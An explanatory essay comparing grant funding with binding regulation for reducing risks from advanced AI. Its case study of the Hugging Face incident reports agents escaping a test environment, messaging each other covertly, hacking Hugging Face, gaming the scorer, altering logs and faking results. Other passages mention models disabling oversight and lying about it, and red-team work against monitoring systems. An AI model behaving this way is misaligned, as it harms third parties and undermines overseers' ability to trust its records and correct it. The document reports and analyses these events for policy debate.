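# Binding regulation versus grant funding as ways to manage the risks of advanced AI

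## What do the two approaches consist of, and what are they meant to prevent?

Grant funding and binding regulation are two broad ways to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under the grant-funded approach, a charitable foundation or a government pays for safety research, independent testing, training and advocacy, but gains no power to compel the companies that build AI systems. Binding regulation places legal duties on those companies and enforces them through penalties, orders or court action. Voluntary commitments are public promises that a company can break without legal penalty. Policy debates usually group them with grants because neither can force anyone to act.

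The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, reason, program and operate a computer across many fields. In late 2026 the leading three developers, all American, are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). All three sell access to their best models but keep the models private. Other companies release open-weight models, whose "weights", the numbers a model acquires in training, are published so that anyone can download and run a copy. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Meta among these companies. On 1 September closed models held the top four places in an index of model ability reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and open-weight models held the next four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*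 (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### The risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest international account of the dangers. More than 100 experts advised on it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It contains no policy recommendations, so people on both sides of the dispute can cite it.

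Mass-casualty misuse is the danger that someone uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. A model can draft laboratory instructions and, perhaps more importantly, troubleshoot failed experiments, a skill people otherwise learn through lab work. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Researchers are unsure how much real danger this adds, and try to measure it with "uplift studies", which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Treaties and national laws limit work on actual weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and tested weaker models.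 A more recent one found that a model helped substantially. Some experts still think that the difficulty of obtaining equipment and regulated materials would stop most novices.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Defenders can use the same AI capabilities to find and fix flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

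Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that people can regain it only with extreme effort or losses, if at all. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to defeat oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computing. Laboratory experiments have produced limited forms of the ability and the tendency. When researchers gave models a goal to reach "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Models also now regularly recognise when a prompt is a test, which makes test results harder to trust.

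Experts disagree widely about this last risk. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. More data on present models would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where companies will deploy them.

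The evidence in the 2026 report stops in December 2025, and one of its more reassuring findings is out of date. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could not yet work alone for long. The best could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By September 2026, Mozilla put the leading closed models at tasks of 8 to 12 hours. That figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a looser standard, so the jump is smaller than it looks, but there is little doubt that agents can now handle longer tasks.

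This is why much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, rather than present models. AGI-level risk is the chance of very large or irreversible harm from AGI or more capable systems, including mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control. Governments deciding how to respond face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Early action may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed.

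### From grant to ban

The available measures lie on a single scale of regulatory intensity, meaning how much a measure restricts developers.

| Step | Who decides | Who pays | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder picks projects; researchers choose whether to apply | A foundation or the taxpayer | Nothing; the money goes elsewhere |
| Prize | The sponsor sets a goal; anyone eligible may compete | The sponsor pays winners; losers bear their own costs | Nothing |
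| Voluntary commitment | The developer | The developer | Bad publicity, perhaps lost customers |
| Disclosure duty | The legislature sets what developers must publish | The developer, mainly in staff time | A fine or court order |
| Mandatory audit | The law requires a review; an outside auditor judges | Usually the developer | A fine or court order |
| Binding standard | A legislature or agency sets a minimum level of safety | The developer, and customers through prices | Fines, or an order to fix or withdraw the model |
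| Licence | An authority approves or rejects each application | The developer, through fees and delay; often the taxpayer too | The developer may not lawfully proceed |
| Halt or ban | A legislature, an agency, or states by treaty | The developer, and everyone who would have used the model | Court orders, seizure or criminal penalties |

Grant funding pays for work that nobody is required to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research a funder could support, including better tests of AI systems, methods for assessing the risk of losing control, secure testing facilities, and ways to verify that a finished system works as specified. Grants pay for effort, but a funder can also pay for results by offering a prize, as DARPA did in its contest.

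Voluntary commitments often concern safety frameworks, the published documents in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers each promised to publish one. Governments can also sponsor voluntary measures. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit unreleased models for official review up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners. Liu (2026) points out in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that, on paper, a company that declines risks only reputational damage and public scrutiny. Lawyers call such measures soft law and enforceable ones hard law. How soft or hard a measure is depends on the consequences of refusing it, whoever issued it.

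The main division is therefore between voluntary commitments and disclosure duties, because a state can punish a company that refuses to comply with a disclosure duty or any stricter rule. A company deciding whether to comply will consider the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that a regulator or court imposes it. If regulators impose a $10 million fine in one case out of ten, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training one model.

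A disclosure duty lets a company build what it likes as long as it publishes information such as its test results. An audit adds an outsider who checks the model or the company's procedures. A binding standard sets a minimum requirement, as fuel-economy rules do for cars. Under licensing, a company may not train, use or release a model until an authority approves it. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, compares this to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also moves from lighter to stricter measures. It starts with voluntary certification, then proceeds to an authority that turns safety standards into binding rules and punishes breaches, and ends with a possible licence for deploying frontier models, and potentially even for developing them.

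A higher, more restrictive step does not always give more protection. A grant to a tester who finds a serious flaw may prevent more harm than a disclosure duty that companies satisfy with boilerplate. A rule's effect also depends on whom it covers. Legislators often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model after training by using more computation when it answers questions, which makes such thresholds less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover large developers as companies instead of covering particular models or uses. Under either approach, firms have reason to influence a regulator with real power. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns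 of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates, and says powerful incumbents would be the likely beneficiaries.

### Missing knowledge and bad incentives

Two ideas from economics, externalities and public goods, explain why anyone would want both rules and funding. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a decision, so the decision-maker ignores it. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) uses the example of a factory whose owner pays for labour and steel, and so takes care not to waste them, but does not pay for the smoke that the neighbours breathe. The owner has no economic reason to reduce the smoke, so markets produce too much of it. A public good is something many people can use without paying, such as a weather forecast. Once a forecast is published, a million people can use it at no extra cost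 and the forecaster cannot easily charge them, so markets produce too few forecasts.

AI has both problems. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared many potential AI harms to pollution and tobacco, because they may fall on society rather than on the developer. It also gave the main counterargument, that a company that releases risky models may lose its users' trust, and acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market. The case therefore rests mostly on theory and on evidence from other industries.

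Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has since worked out part of the theory. The paper presents a mathematical model in which one provider, comparable to a frontier developer, trains an AI system and several competing firms build products on it. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because it bears the full cost of its safety training while the fees return only part of the benefit. A legal minimum raises safety spending in the model, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider from the market. Tsoy deals with everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified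 advice and sets catastrophic risks aside. The shortfall is plausibly larger for catastrophic risks, since many victims would have no dealings with the developer or its customers, so prices would not reflect their losses.

Safety research, like a weather forecast, can benefit people who did not pay for it. A laboratory that develops and publishes a better test for dangerous knowledge bears the whole cost, while its rivals use the test for free. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier developers do too little safety research partly because of these spillovers and the high upfront cost.

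Grant funding can supply missing knowledge, but bad incentives call for rules. A fine cannot by itself produce a test that nobody yet knows how to build, and a grant to a university does not change the profit a developer makes by releasing a month before its competitors. Jaffe and colleagues reach the same conclusion for pollution. They find that markets produce too little clean technology, both because polluters do not pay for their smoke and because inventors cannot collect the full value of their inventions. They consider research funding a costly substitute for limits or charges on pollution. It works better alongside them, partly because limits create demand for research, since a factory that must cut its emissions will pay for a cheaper filter. They allow that where governments have put off such limits, funding technology may be one of the main tools left, and worth using if its benefits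 exceed its costs.

The comparison with pollution favours binding rules, but it is weakened by the fact that an inspector can measure smoke, while a legislator who wanted to cap the risk from an AI model would have no dependable way to measure it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", where tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and developers cannot yet give quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harm. This is a good reason to fund the science of testing early, but a weaker reason to delay all rules, because disclosure duties and incident reporting can supply some of the missing evidence.

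In practice the approaches combine, and one can develop into another. Liu describes how NIST, the US standards agency, issued a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, which the White House made compulsory for federal agencies in 2017, with their technology budgets at stake. Several states later gave companies that follow such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. A voluntary privacy code from 2012 achieved little by comparison, and nobody in Congress sponsored the 2015 draft bill to enforce it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's ability to press its own agencies and contractors through budgets and purchasing, leverage it lacked over private companies across the economy. Liu expects federal purchasing to give the government similar leverage over AI companies, which seems right for developers that want federal contracts but doubtful for the rest.

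GovAI likewise treats self-regulation as a useful start that will probably be insufficient without government intervention, and the French AI safety centre CeSIA wants national rules to build on the companies' own measures. The dispute is over which approach to rely on more. People who think ignorance is the main obstacle will put money and political effort into research first, and keep regulation light until the tests improve. Those more worried about competition for customers will expect better research to change little until companies have to act on the findings.

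## What has grant funding achieved, and where does it stop?

Grant funding for AI safety is expected to roughly triple in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its funding comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune.

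| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own plan for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Manifund's estimate; no published list of AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A ceiling that includes some causes other than AI |
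| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A target; over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly grants recommended in its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Its own forecast for one round |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | Mostly estimates |

The table counts some money twice. Moskovitz, for example, donates through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and some funders make grants to others on the list. Manifund thinks the overlaps are too small to matter much. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives slightly different figures: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion if 2026 stays on track. These cover technical safety research, security, and recruiting and training people. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher partly because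 it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

Public money is much scarcer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has made its first 60 grants and has £27 million in total, some of it from private backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The developers' joint fund is smaller still. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports just over $5 million for 11 projects, and Manifund says the fund now appears to be winding down.

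The companies have far more money than the funders. A year of grants from all thirteen funders would pay for training only a handful of frontier models, at hundreds of millions of dollars each. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. That is about 800 times the year's grants. Market value indicates how much a developer can raise for computing and salaries, though it is not a budget. Safety researchers don't need to match the developers' spending, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but they do have to compete with them for staff and computing time.

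### How a grant is meant to reduce risk

A grant reduces risk only if the money reaches capable researchers, they produce a useful method or finding, a developer adopts it, and it prevents some harm.

The largest current grant of this kind went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. In July 2026 it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that AI models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory gives researchers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments aimed at a higher score do. Resolution will therefore give teams of researchers large amounts of computing, much of it to run AI models that do part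 of the theoretical work. It plans no large training runs of its own.

Resolution may struggle to hire. Only $108 million of its grant is fixed, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. It will pay well above the norm for universities and charities but won't match the shares that frontier developers offer their staff. Funders are short of people too. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. For applicants seeking small grants, the shortage is of money. Manifund reports that a $1 million round this summer funded 33 of 581 applications.

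Research can also fail to produce a method. Resolution says it may instead find evidence of why alignment is hard. That would be worth knowing, but it would reduce risk only if developers or governments changed their plans as a result. Funders also struggle to tell which research is working, whereas a malaria charity can count cases. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms this philanthropy targets lie in the future, so donors get little feedback on their strategies. This matters more when one foundation supplies over half the money, because its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving has also reduced its checks on grants to move faster, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it.

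Developers decide whether to adopt ideas from grant-funded work, but such work has had one clear success in getting an idea adopted. METR is a small nonprofit with no legal power that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In 2023 it proposed that developers measure their models' dangerous abilities and commit to stronger safeguards as those abilities grow. Many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea, including the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Adoption alone doesn't show how well the companies have kept to those policies.

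A method can also fail after a developer adopts it. Money or contacts meant to improve safety can speed up AI development instead. In an early example given by Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to his main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which is now Google's AI laboratory. This was an introduction, not a grant, but it shows how close the safety field has been to the companies from the start.

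Grants have also paid for outside scrutiny that few other bodies could have provided. METR's *Updates* list reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and tests of new models before release. They also list a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a METR employee looked for ways around Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published by June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge.

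### The Hugging Face investigation

Within weeks, OpenAI's agents did something close to this. In July 2026 the company was testing how well some of its agents could hack. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it disclosed their role publicly a day later.

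OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Redwood, a nonprofit laboratory, works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces Redwood's funding to an award from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the models write out as they go. The investigators took no payment.

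They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One internal model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5%.

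The investigators' most important finding was that most of the agents that joined the attack wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours of making contact with each other, but worried, wrongly, that the scorer would fail them for cheating. A smaller number wanted solutions, which was the motive OpenAI (2026) gave in its first statement. Some agents also tried to alter the logs of what they had done, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, though the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

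This changes what a developer would need to fix. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have hidden them better. But agents that tamper with records to satisfy a scorer threaten the evidence developers use to supervise them, even if the tampering isn't aimed at any human. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion by itself, but outsiders would have had little reason to trust its account.

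The investigation was also narrow. In July METR had set out what a proper investigation of such incidents should cover, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says the central questions were what drove the agents to misbehave and how training had produced those motives. The agreement with OpenAI left out root causes, as well as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators could not examine the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

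The investigators also had no access to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either, so the investigators could not rerun the test with small changes to see what set the behaviour off. They had too little time to read all the transcripts themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyse them, although one of those models had taken part in the incident. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong pointed to a passage in which one of the models doing the analysis failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive act was malicious. The investigators found no sign that the model had done this on purpose.

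Some of these readers went too far in concluding that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI set the terms, could redact the text and could refuse access next time. According to the report's opening statement, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI had also planned for only two days of access, but it invited the investigators back twice when the data proved insufficient, and it covered computing worth about $400,000. The finding about motive contradicted the company's first account. The investigators seem to have been free to answer the questions within their remit honestly, though they had the least independence in choosing those questions.

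### What consent cannot provide

OpenAI could have refused all of this. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI note that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. No US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. After a plane crash, by contrast, the airline must preserve the wreckage and its records, and the National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence. Arnold and Llerena want a similar body for AI that could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Their proposal would keep grant-funded expertise and give it legal backing.

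Representative Casar's office wrote to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for public release. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. The lawsuits over the incident may reveal more, because courts can order a company to disclose documents.

METR and Redwood also had no authority to make OpenAI stop a test, retire a model or delay a release. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so even a firm promise to let outsiders test models before release would not have covered it. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them at release is not enough. OpenAI had also given METR access to its internal models for the Frontier Risk Report. Grants had funded a relevant warning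 and it had reached OpenAI, but nobody was required to act on it in time.

OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems after the incident, even though this slowed its research, and it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that it also slowed its frontier development while it strengthened safeguards. The investigators deserve little credit for these changes, because OpenAI announced the first controls in July, before they had reported. The break-in and the publicity probably mattered more. In October, though, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Voluntary access can therefore grow after a good first experience, but OpenAI still decides how much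 to grant and which weaknesses to fix.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, defends philanthropy's role mainly on grounds of speed. In an interview described by The Next Web, he argued that government will not build guardrails as fast and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. In his view, philanthropy can pay for public goods until regulators are ready. He also said that the government AI safety institutes in the US and Britain have struggled to keep their staff.

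Grant funding can move quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the founder, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution's grant took six weeks. METR and Redwood published their findings 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, because donors had been funding their expertise since long before the investigation. A new government agency would have had to hire such people first. But the investigation was also fast because OpenAI agreed to it. Philanthropy can prepare investigators quickly, but it cannot get them into a company that refuses access.

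Another reply is that compulsion matters less when safety methods are cheap. Developers already want to prevent break-ins, which embarrass them and invite lawsuits, so they may gladly use a good method that someone else has paid to invent. The spread of METR's idea for safeguards supports this, as does OpenAI's closer reading of its agents' reasoning since July. If that is right, funders should concentrate on making safety cheaper. However, OpenAI could already read its agents' reasoning before July and did not do so well enough to catch 1,200 agents. Some methods are also inherently expensive, such as holding back a profitable model for months. Developers are least likely to adopt these voluntarily, and AGI-level risks may require them.

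### Money tied to AI companies

Most of the money for this work has so far come from fortunes made outside the AI industry, chiefly at Facebook, but that is changing. The Next Web cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, twenty times the 2026 total for AI safety, though only part of it would go to AI safety. The estimate also depends on share prices.

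Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the company's listing value, to a public benefit fund, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, adds that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation-matching scheme. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion.

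The Next Web argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink with them, just when checking matters more. It is right about the budget, and the loss could be serious for a nonprofit that hired expecting steady growth. It is less certain that checking would matter more, because a crash would also leave developers with less to spend on new models. Grants that run for several years offer some protection. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

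Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. A donor whose wealth consists of Anthropic or OpenAI shares loses money if a grantee's findings lead the public or a government to restrict that company. Even if the donor never interferes, researchers may avoid subjects that could jeopardize their next grant. Anthropic's fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary. Anthropic has said that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, which limits its political influence but also means the money cannot be used to lobby for binding rules.

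Unlike other grantmakers, the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so in principle it could insist on safety measures that METR and Redwood can only recommend. In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its own board. Yet its grants depend on the value of the company it would be restraining. Manifund notes that by November the foundation had not published the list of AI safety grants it had been finalising in June, so outsiders cannot yet judge whom it supports.

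Several organisations have taken steps to avoid such conflicts. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it by default donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy funding does not favour companies it has a stake in. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, even though they may soon be among the richest donors in the field.

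These rules have drawbacks and gaps. METR gives up money it could use, and its rule will become harder to apply as Anthropic wealth enters the pooled funds that also support METR. It also accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses. Independent donors could pay for this use if the companies stopped providing it for free, but they could not replace access to unreleased models and internal records.

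## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary commitments, but there is too little public evidence to show how many. They have mostly done what was easy or good for business, such as describing what their models can do. Anthropic's pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, probably the most demanding promise, lasted two years and five months.

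### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House attached no penalties for breaking the commitments and set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

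Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

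A company earned a point on an indicator if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

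| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images traceable | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find flaws | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
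| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies make no audio or image models and got most of their points by default. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The bottom score has two values because the study scores Palantir inconsistently. The text gives Palantir zero for protecting model weights, which produces the 17% in the abstract, but the table gives it full marks, which produces 23%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, which matters a great deal for preventing misuse because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

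These figures measure disclosure. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, so a company with a low score may have kept its promises without saying so. A company could guard its weights well and disclose little about how, because the details would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably say more without harm.

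The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what counted as keeping a promise to "protect children" or "advance privacy". Some promises also suited some signers badly, since a company that hardly develops models has few model weights to protect.

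The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 published their models' capabilities, but they may have done so anyway as advertising. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the early signers' high scores are due more to those existing practices than to signing. Testing this would require knowing each company's practices before it signed, and nobody collected that information. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to meet it and whether they changed anything.

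In an earlier check described by Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven signers directly and reached similar conclusions. The six that replied had done more on testing, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information or rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next round of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024, was more specific. Each of the 16 signers promised to publish a safety framework. The signers were a more international group than the White House's and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

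Many of them kept their promise around the time of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay written at the summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. This is better evidence that a promise can change behaviour than the White House scores are, because several companies produced a document they had not had before, at about the time governments and reporters would be asking for it.

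However, publishing a framework is much easier than obeying one. Each company writes its own, decides which abilities count as dangerous, judges whether a model has them, and can rewrite the document later. Wildeford gives the older example of Google, which said in 2018, after staff protests, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He allows that the change may have been justified. But outsiders have no way to stop a company from withdrawing a voluntary commitment, whether its reasons are good or bad.

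### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

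On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. The company said it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also cited heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

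In place of the pause, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and makes recommendations for the whole industry. These changes have had some effect, since METR has reviewed several of the risk reports. But Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, so anyone who wants to hold the company to it must first check which version applies.

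Anthropic has a good argument that a pause by one company might do little except give customers and influence to a less careful rival. However, the argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which it is badly placed to judge. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters most when competition is strong, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If the commitment lapses then, it offers little protection when people would most need it. Semafor adds that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

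In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, a group of critics cited the change in criticizing the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, promoted the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution.

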